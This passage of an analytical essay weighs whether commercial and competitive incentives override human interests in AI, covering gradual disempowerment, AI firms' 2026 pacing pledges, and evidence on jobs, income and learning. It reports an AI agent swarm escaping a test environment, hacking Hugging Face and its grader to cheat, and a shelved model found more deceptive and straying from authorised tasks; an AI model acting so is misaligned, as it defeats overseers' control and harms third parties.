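Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, raised a natural objection. If people own all the AI systems, they get the profits, so it's hard to see how humanity as a whole has become poorer.

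Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that people could keep their influence by owning capital. AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for its owners to supervise, so they would have less and less say in how it uses their money. They also cite an argument that owning capital doesn't protect anyone's power during rapid technological change. The English landed aristocracy, for example, began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights also last only as long as a state enforces them, and people who live entirely on dividends would have no wages to fall back on if they lost their property.

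The aristocracy is a slightly odd example, because it lost power to other people. If AI makes a few owners immensely powerful, most people will have lost control, but humans will still hold it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, guesses that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. For the override claim, it hardly matters whether power goes to machines or to a small group of shareholders, as long as most people lose it and would have chosen otherwise.

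Wiblin's objection is therefore strongest if ownership is widespread. Anthropic's stock market listing widens ownership a little, since ordinary investors can now buy its shares, but many people have no savings to invest.

### Can't voters stop it?

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of company for AI agents and considers whether this would speed up human disempowerment. It argues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They could, for example, ban AI from critical sectors or allow an AI-run company to grow only if it had a record of trustworthiness.

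Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue, but they worry that politicians will increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means, until voters choose people who decide very little. Formal power can outlive real power, as it has in Britain, where the King doesn't set taxes although the tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs.

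British history also supports the other side. Charles I was executed in 1649 after a civil war, and James II fled a revolution in 1688. Kings noticed that they were losing power, and voters may notice too. Voters also have an advantage over the kings, because they can pass laws now, while companies and governments still need them.

Such laws would be costly to keep. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more money is lost by limiting AI, the more companies gain by evading the limit, and that a country which limits AI alone may fall behind one that doesn't. They regard limits mainly as stopgaps, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They still think intervention is possible, and suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and making democratic processes faster.

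### Could aligned AI advise people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. Humans can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. An AI that really shared their goals might govern better than they do, and refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. Such an AI could presumably also warn people if they were about to give up too much control.

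Duvenaud replies that ordinary competition can still produce a race to the bottom, even if your own AI is perfectly aligned with you. Suppose every shopkeeper in a town asks an honest AI whether to replace the staff with machines. Each AI says yes, because otherwise the shop next door will do it first and charge less. The advice is correct for each shopkeeper, but the staff were also the town's customers, and once every shop has replaced them, they can't afford to buy anything.

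As with the hockey players, better advice to each shopkeeper wouldn't solve the problem, because it comes from competition rather than ignorance. The AIs would have to negotiate on the shopkeepers' behalf and make sure that everybody kept the agreement. Kulveit and colleagues also propose something similar, AI delegates that represent people's interests. They and their critic seem closer here than they first appear, and disagree mostly about whether such agreements would come in time.

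### Is there time to respond?

Another objection in the critique is that people might be able to deal with these problems as they appear. That would be easier if AI's effects arrive as slowly as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that the process may weaken people's means of reacting to it. Workers who strike while they are hard to replace have a good chance of winning, but if they wait until the harm is undeniable, employers may no longer need them. Slow change gives people more time, but this helps only if they act while they still have influence, and they could take rising wages in the early years as a sign that nothing is wrong.

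Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this picture too passive. He argues that gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes things worse but none that restrains it, and show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In real life, people form movements, fight over new technologies and act on what they expect to happen. The most important upheavals might even come before the technology, caused by people who believe it is coming.

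Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about resistance, and it is hard to imagine most of a country losing its livelihood without protest. But he doesn't show that resistance would succeed. He expects conflict to make more outcomes possible, and some of those could be worse. An army of machines would also change who wins such a conflict, which is one reason Kulveit and colleagues worry about the state.

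### What has already happened?

Much of the older comparison describes the present. Companies put revenue ahead of people's interests when the two conflict, and politicians do the same with votes. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI companies already have reasons to resist regulation that would cut their future profits, that states are competing over AI research, and that some people are trying to reduce the stigma of romance with a chatbot.

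These facts show that the incentives exist, but not that people have lost the power to change them. Companies and governments still need people for nearly everything they do. The claims that AI will end this need and that the losses will spread from one system to the others are predictions.

The prediction that people will never recover their influence is the hardest to support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Depending on AI or temporarily delegating decisions to it isn't enough. A country that let AI write all its laws wouldn't meet this definition if its voters could still take back control of lawmaking.

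Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking signs of the change, such as how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and how complicated laws become. Legal complexity is probably a poor measure, since tax law was hard to understand long before AI. A clearer warning would be a government that could no longer enforce a rule most voters wanted and their representatives passed, because it depended on the AI systems the rule was meant to limit.

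## Would AI companies slow down if they could?

AI companies, like voters and regulators, could slow AI down, and in 2026 many of the people who run them said they wanted to. Two of the largest companies then held something back, so we can compare what they said with what they did.

### What insiders asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees in July 2026, asked for tools to pace AI, not an immediate slowdown. It said the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that the world might need "the option to buy time".

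Senior people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*. When it had 1,134 signatures, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, so it is better evidence of opinion at Anthropic than in the industry as a whole. About a quarter of the signatories withheld their names.

In a personal comment added to *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would help but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". In another, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Schulman's comment suggests that companies could already be doing more about the problem Gao describes.

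Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

The other was an incident at OpenAI. A swarm of AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. They also attacked targets unrelated to those tasks and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

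Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed it. Models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and he compares studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

- Every frontier company gives independent evaluators, such as METR, the same sort of access as its employees.
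- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and to verify them.

Anthropic immediately promised to let outside evaluators monitor it, without waiting for anyone else, but at this stage it had made slowing down depend on others. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but they don't slow it down.

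Dario Amodei's rivals quickly backed his call to slow down. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Musk agreed within hours. Altman then wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Leaders at Google also agreed within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) notes that Altman had already called for a compact between Washington and Beijing.

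The best-known dissenter was Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes his advice from a conference in San Francisco: "Run as fast as you can." Nvidia sells chips to most of the competitors, so it profits from a race whoever wins.

Agreeing with a rival on social media costs almost nothing, so the companies' decisions are better evidence of what they want.

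### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The original policy, published in 2023, matched stricter safeguards to more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would decide how fast AI advanced, and careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research.

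This is the middle form of the override claim, written into a company's own policy. It is also convenient for a company to believe. The argument holds only if a company that paused would fall behind for good and if that company's work makes the rest of the industry safer. It applies much better to a long pause than to a delay of a few weeks.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about the revision, describes how such policies are also meant to help lawmakers, who will find it easier to require a safety measure if many developers have adopted it or at least agree that it is important. The writer hoped that voluntary measures would become a minimum for regulation if politicians were keen to act, and thought they might be the best anyone could get otherwise. Neither outcome requires companies to make unbreakable promises.

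That is a reasonable defence of having a policy, but a weaker one of this change. People most need a promise to pause when competitors are pressing ahead, and Anthropic cited that situation as its reason for dropping the promise. The company knew about the more cautious path and rejected it because of competition, which is the kind of evidence the second test requires. It is weaker evidence for the third test, because Anthropic predicted the downsides of a pause without trying one.

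### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

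In November OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It had cancelled one release while competing with other companies, but it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that same November. Epoch AI found that Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the record holder on Epoch's index. OpenAI was therefore roughly level with the leader again within weeks of the cancellation.

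The case counts against the idea that companies can't hold anything back, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons for holding back. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or ignores their instructions, and OpenAI had already been through a bad release with the flattering version of GPT-4o. We would learn more from how a company handled a model that customers loved but that was dangerous mainly to other people.

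A company can also hold back a release without slowing its research. It can use the unreleased model to help build the next one, which is the process that worries Amodei most.

### What Anthropic did in November

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later its chief executive published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out principles for legislation and the steps Anthropic was taking on its own.

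The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the main steps Anthropic has taken. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. It had pushed back full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new models. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

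Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Moving staff may be the hardest of these steps to fake, because good researchers are scarce and a company that only wanted good publicity could have given up something less valuable.

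#### How much is six weeks?

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026). If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead.

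EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus for its share sale, about a pretraining delay of more than a month. That delay was meant to make its models harder to steal, which was also one of the reasons given in the essay, so the two delays are probably the same. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned that safety measures might slow it down compared with its competitors and affect its revenue.

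#### How much is fourteen days?

After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The Straits Times links the gap to pressure from investors and the race. Amodei says the 14-day wait is an experiment and may get longer.

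A 14-day wait delays the next model by less than 14 days, because researchers can go on using the previous model in the meantime. Suppose a new model lets them work r times as fast as the old one. A wait of w days then delays the next model by

w × (1 − 1/r) days

as long as that model takes longer than the wait to develop.

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
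|---|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The design is sensible because the wait has the most effect when each model is far better than the last, which is when recursive self-improvement would be hardest to control. But at the speeds in the first two rows, Anthropic's own version delays each of its models by a week or less, so it is a much smaller sacrifice than the six-week delay.

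#### What did investors make of it?

Anthropic had sold its shares at $83, and The Straits Times reports that the price dipped below that in the week before the essay. On the day Amodei published it, the shares were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading. They closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to ABC News.

One day's trading can't show whether investors liked the delay or were reacting to something else. Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend about Anthropic using AI to defeat encryption. The prospectus had also probably already revealed the delay. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that AI stocks fell in September, in the week after Amodei and his rivals called for a slowdown, but that fall is just as hard to explain. The November rise does show that a company can announce a delay without its share price collapsing, so the simplest version of the trap is wrong.

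### The race to the top

Amodei has a theory for why his company should build AI even if he thinks it is moving too fast. In this theory, which he calls the race to the top, a company that behaves responsibly makes its competitors behave better too.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a researcher with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, Amodei asks the researcher to tell the other companies why. He writes that once a few people have done this, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. For instance, if a bank chose a model because it was secure, every other AI company would have a reason to improve its models' security. Companies can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

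The theory doesn't assume that anyone is unselfish. Other companies copy the practice because they want talent and sales. This probably works best for practices outsiders can see, such as publishing a risk report or giving an evaluator a desk in the building. A job candidate can't easily tell how carefully a company trains its models, so competition for candidates gives companies less reason to train them carefully.

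For example, Altman endorsed Amodei's essay and promised the same day to admit independent evaluators to OpenAI. The waiting period will be a harder test, because a company that copies it would slow down somewhat.

Amodei admits that the theory contains "a real tension". A company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but leading also speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or a good part of its lead for its mission.

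Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this tension is a reason to reject the bargain. Anthropic races towards superintelligence to run its race to the top, and other companies copy both. The extra speed might be justified if the safety standard at "the top" were good enough, but Mowshowitz considers that standard woefully inadequate. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place or joint first. Amodei accepts that this is possible but thinks it works less well.

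A made-up example shows what they disagree about. Suppose that without Anthropic, the industry would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If Anthropic's example leads its rivals to take precautions that cut the risk by a quarter, the risk falls to 15%. But if Anthropic's presence at the frontier also makes everyone move faster, and this raises the risk by half, it ends up at 22.5%, higher than without Anthropic. With those precautions, the strategy helps only if the extra speed raises the risk by less than a third.

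Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has led other companies to take precautions or to speed up. The precautions are easier to see, because companies announce them, while a company that speeds up to catch Anthropic is unlikely to say so. This probably makes the race to the top look more successful than it is. But OpenAI, Google and others would have competed without Anthropic, so it can be responsible for only part of the speed.

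Mowshowitz has a smaller worry about the recruitment story, though he likes the idea. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit in there, and may praise its safety practices for that reason. Other companies could then overestimate how much candidates care about safety. This mistake would usually have a good effect, but the effect wouldn't last if the companies found out.

### Trapped, unwilling or self-interested?

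People explain this record in three ways. Some think companies are trapped by competition, some think they are free to slow down and choose not to, and others think the calls for a slowdown serve the companies making them. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Companies are… | If a limit binds everyone | If they hold back alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trapped | They support it, even at some cost to themselves | They do little, and those that do more lose ground |
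| Free but unwilling | They accept mild limits and oppose a full stop | They could do much more and still survive |
| Looking after themselves | They support limits that hurt their rivals more | They do it when it is cheap or useful |

#### Trapped

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin, who previously worked on national security reviews of foreign investment at the US Treasury, argues that the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Even if their leaders sincerely want to slow down, he argues, financial markets push them to go faster.

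The waiting period fits this pattern well. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone but adopts 14 days unilaterally, much as a hockey player might vote to require helmets and still play without one. Anthropic's revised scaling policy also fits, since the company cited its rivals' behaviour as the reason for the change.

The evidence gives less support to the rest of the prediction, that companies lose ground when they hold back. OpenAI shelved a model and soon caught up with the leader, and Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after the largest share sale on record. If companies are trapped in a race, they still have some freedom to slow down.

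A company can probably slow down for about as long as its lead over competitors. A company that is three months ahead can spend six weeks on safety and still be in front, as the leading team does in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model. OpenAI and Anthropic have held back for weeks, but neither has tried holding back for a year. The middle form of the claim is therefore wrong about short delays, though it remains untested for long ones.

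#### Free but unwilling

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic could simply stop. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have described the car as slowing only to 85 km/h.

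Häggström supposes that Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control of its AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would then delay that loss by 84 days. He calls this estimate optimistic, partly because it assumes that no progress happens during the wait. If each model doubled the speed of research and work continued with the old one, the delay would be only 42 days. Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. His calculation leaves out the six-week pretraining delay, but including it wouldn't change his conclusion.

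This reading has some support from Amodei, who calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Since he finds it undesirable, he presumably wouldn't stop AI development even if every other company offered to. He wants the benefits of AI, doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first, and believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

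So Häggström and Amodei disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is. An honest disagreement about danger doesn't pass the second test, even if one side is badly mistaken. Incentives may still influence the disagreement, though, because Amodei is a billionaire thanks to Anthropic and changing his mind would be expensive.

Anthropic is also probably less free to slow down than Häggström assumes. EconoTimes reports that the company had $33.2 billion in revenue over nine months and has committed to spend $900.9 billion on infrastructure, which is about 20 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic could pause for six weeks, but it could hardly stop developing new models for several years without breaking its contracts. It signed those contracts voluntarily, so it is partly responsible for this constraint.

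In other ways the company has more freedom than most. Its directors must weigh its public-benefit purpose and other people's interests alongside shareholders' interests. A trust whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake has authority over some board seats. The company warned investors in its prospectus that these duties could hurt the value of their shares.

If Anthropic stopped, the frontier would keep moving, perhaps a little more slowly, because OpenAI has a model about as good. Häggström supports a proposal called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Raising awareness matters because a stop by one company would achieve much more if it persuaded governments or rivals to act. Scott Alexander has argued against SURA, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have defended it.

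Häggström's main claim is about what Amodei ought to do. The third test is about what would happen afterwards, and a company's restraint can pass it if a rival takes over the work. Häggström could therefore be right that Anthropic should stop even if the middle form of the override claim is true.

#### Looking after themselves

Dave Karpf, who studies the manifestos of technology executives, offers the most suspicious reading. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. He says the proposals in the September plan "all benefit Anthropic". Anthropic wants the government to require testing and auditing that the company already does, and Karpf notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Altman, by contrast, said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's.

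A limit on everyone would tend to keep the current leaders ahead, and Karpf wrote his essay when Anthropic was winning. Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". According to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, he has also backed three bills that would tighten controls on chip exports, which would hold back Chinese competitors. Germany's digital minister raised the problem in response to the November essay, saying that Europe was still catching up and that slowing down at its expense wasn't the best idea.

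Karpf's most detailed objection is to the embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn will eventually apply to join the company, while the money to pay them the same will come from people who have invested heavily in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accountants who approved its books. Bank supervisors can do their job, he argues, because the government places them in the bank and can fine it.

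METR's first findings don't settle whether he is right. The doubling in Anthropic's pace alarmed many people worried about safety but may have pleased investors, and Anthropic decided which parts of the evidence to redact. It would be more reassuring if evaluators published something that clearly hurt the company's business and still kept their access.

Some of Amodei's positions are hard to explain as self-interest. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that AI companies should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they comply with every AI law, and that states should be able to pass stricter rules than the federal government's in most areas. A company seeking protection from lawsuits and regulators would ask for the opposite. Others judge Anthropic by what it does in private. Semblen reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said the company's lobbying had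 undermined AI regulation.

Altman's agreement is also hard to explain under Karpf's reading. If a slowdown would keep Anthropic ahead, OpenAI should have opposed it. But Altman may have expected that no slowdown would happen, or hoped that Anthropic would slow down first.

Even if Karpf is right about motives, the proposals could still be good for the public. A helmet rule can be good for hockey even if a player supports it only to protect his own head. But self-interested motives are a reason to check the details of a proposal, especially if the people making it would profit from it.

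Later decisions could distinguish between the three readings better than anything that has happened so far. If OpenAI and Google adopted a 14-day wait and Anthropic then lengthened its own, its rivals would seem to have been holding it back, but if Anthropic stayed at 14 days, competition would be a much weaker excuse. If Congress proposed a 90-day wait for everyone, we could see which companies lobbied for it.

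## Are people better off for AI, and do they want this pace?

Whether incentives already override human interests depends on what AI does for the public, not on what the leaders of AI companies want. More than a billion people use AI, mostly by choice, which is a good reason to think it helps them. Large majorities of Americans also tell pollsters they prefer a cautious pace, which is compatible with AI helping them.

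### What users would want for giving up AI

Many people use chatbots for free, so the price is a poor guide to what chatbots are worth to them. Economists instead look at how much money people would want in return for giving up a product. The value people get from it beyond what they pay is called consumer surplus.

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used this method in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). They asked American adults to choose between keeping generative AI for a month and taking a payment to go without it. Users wanted about $98 on average. About 82 million American adults used these tools, so the value for 2024 was roughly

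$98 × 12 months × 82 million users ≈ $96 billion

The small difference from the title comes from rounding. The figure would probably be higher now, since more people use the tools and the tools are better.

People can answer such questions carelessly, so some researchers make them back their answers with money. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people talked to four AI assistants and bid for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked one assistant at random and offered the subscription at cost, but only to people who had bid at least that much.

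Under this procedure, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, your best bid is the amount the subscription is worth to you. Suppose that is £4. If you bid £2 and the cost is £3, you miss a purchase that would have left you £1 better off. If you bid £6 and the cost is £5, you pay £1 more than the subscription is worth to you. Bidding £4 avoids both mistakes.

AI almost certainly causes the benefit these methods measure, because people are putting a price on AI itself. But the price can only reflect what users know, so someone who hasn't noticed that a chatbot is making them worse at writing won't lower their price to account for it. Both methods also measure what one person would lose without AI while everyone else kept using it, a condition that mattered a lot in the TikTok experiment.

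### Seven hours a week

Scientists are among the heaviest users of AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a survey of 637 scientists in the US and the UK for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found that nearly half used AI every day. The scientists said it saved them nearly seven hours a week on average.

These are the scientists' own estimates, and nobody compared these scientists with similar ones who worked without AI. Two of the three organisations behind the survey belong to a company that sells AI. The true saving could easily be several hours smaller and still be large.

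But saving time doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing.

One case shows how AI can speed up research and how the need for experiments still limits it. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes how he gave the problem to an AI agent called Co-Scientist in 2024, before publishing the result. Within two days the agent returned five possible explanations and ranked his team's hypothesis first. Having that hypothesis at the start could have saved the team years, but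 they would still have needed experiments to find out that it was right and the other four weren't.

Some scientists use AI without expecting it to improve their work. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 22% of the American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work. Aiken et al. blame incentives that reward speed and volume, which pressure researchers to use AI regardless of its effect on rigour.

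*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar conflict in tens of millions of papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI research covered about a 5% narrower range of topics. The first figure probably exaggerates AI's effect, because ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, but a tool can still help each scientist's career more than it helps science.

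### Better hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting offers much clearer evidence of a benefit, because forecasts can soon be checked against the storm's actual path. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's hurricane model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. That gives people roughly an extra day to leave.

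Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, compared the model's forecasts with the US National Hurricane Center's official ones in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). In that year's season up to 6 September, the model had predicted storms' paths more accurately, by as much as 30% five days ahead. Both sets of forecasts were for the same storms, so easier weather can't explain the difference.

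AI is clearly the cause here, though nobody has yet measured how many lives the extra day saves. The hurricane model is also a specialised system, not a chatbot. It is good evidence that AI can help people, but weak evidence that they benefit from how fast companies are improving general-purpose models.

### 1.5 million missing office jobs

Some of these benefits may come with fewer jobs for workers. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US that the US is missing 1.5 million white-collar jobs. It has about 31.9 million, but would have about 33.4 million if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. Most of the gap comes from companies hiring fewer people, rather than from layoffs.

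The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. If growth since 2019 had been about two-thirds of a percentage point a year slower for any reason, the same gap would have appeared. The report itself points to higher interest rates and to companies undoing their huge pandemic hiring.

The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), the core white-collar industries have been losing jobs since late 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so AI can hardly have started the decline, although it may have prolonged it.

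A better way to look for AI's effect is to compare jobs it can do with jobs it can't. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, made this comparison using monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the US. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers held steady.

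Their analysis controls for changes that affect a whole company. If a bank stops hiring because interest rates have gone up, that affects its exposed and unexposed jobs alike, so it can't produce this pattern. The result also held when they excluded technology companies and jobs that people can do from home. The losses were concentrated where AI tends to replace work instead of helping with it, which is what we would expect if AI were responsible. This is the best evidence that some people have lost jobs because of AI, but it covers only young workers in particular occupations, not all 1.5 million.

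By contrast, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in the occupations that used AI most, with no detectable change in employment. Edlich and Slok, who work at the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT, using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. The bottom quarter of earners did worse than average, while top earners had no detectable losses. They estimate the lost income at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

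One study finds that AI affects jobs but hardly affects pay, and the other finds the reverse. Part of the reason may be that Edlich and Slok look at whole occupations, where a small drop in the number of 23-year-olds employed would be easy to overlook. Until somebody reconciles the two, I would trust the payroll study more on jobs, since it follows individual workers, and wouldn't put much weight on the exact wage figures.

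Officials are less worried about AI's current effect on jobs than about its future effect. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a July speech (Federal Reserve, 2026) that there was little evidence that AI had displaced workers across the economy. *US* (IANS, 2026) reports that in November he warned of "serious short-term disruptions" but also said AI was making some workers more productive and even creating new occupations. *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) describes a report which concluded that AI isn't the main or only cause of graduate unemployment.

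### Less than half of the economy's income

International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Gross domestic income is everything people and companies earn from economic activity, including profits. The US is on track for its first year since records began in 1929 in which pay and benefits make up less than half of that income.

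Workers' pay can rise even as their share of income falls, if profits grow faster. But each percentage point of a $33 trillion economy is about $330 billion a year, so workers would gain a lot if their share recovered.

AI has probably caused little of the fall so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a different measure, which covers businesses outside farming. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that this share was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives the latest figure. Workers' share has therefore fallen by about 13 percentage points since 1960, and at least nine of those points were lost before ChatGPT existed.

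That leaves one to four points that AI, along with everything else since 2022, could have influenced. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the economist Gregory Daco, who thinks the economy's recent productivity gains predate AI. AI may also have lowered workers' share without replacing anyone, by making chip companies enormously profitable. The labour share is worth watching because people could lose influence as their work matters less, but it can't yet show that AI is causing that loss.

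### Does using a chatbot harm people?

The best evidence of harm to users comes from a school experiment. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. They randomly assigned classes to use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, or only their notes and textbooks. All the students then took an exam without AI.

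| | Practice marks compared with textbook group | Exam marks compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% higher | About the same |

The help each class got was assigned at random, so AI almost certainly caused the difference. Students with the ordinary chatbot did much better while they had it, but once they lost it they did worse than if they had never used it. They didn't realise they had learned less, so they would have had no reason to complain or stop using it.

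The experiment covered only a few lessons, and the exam followed soon after the practice, so the results can't show that chatbots make people worse at mathematics for life. A few instructions to the chatbot, written with teachers' help, prevented the harm. Whether companies make a chatbot with such instructions the default depends on whether students choose it over one that just gives the answer.

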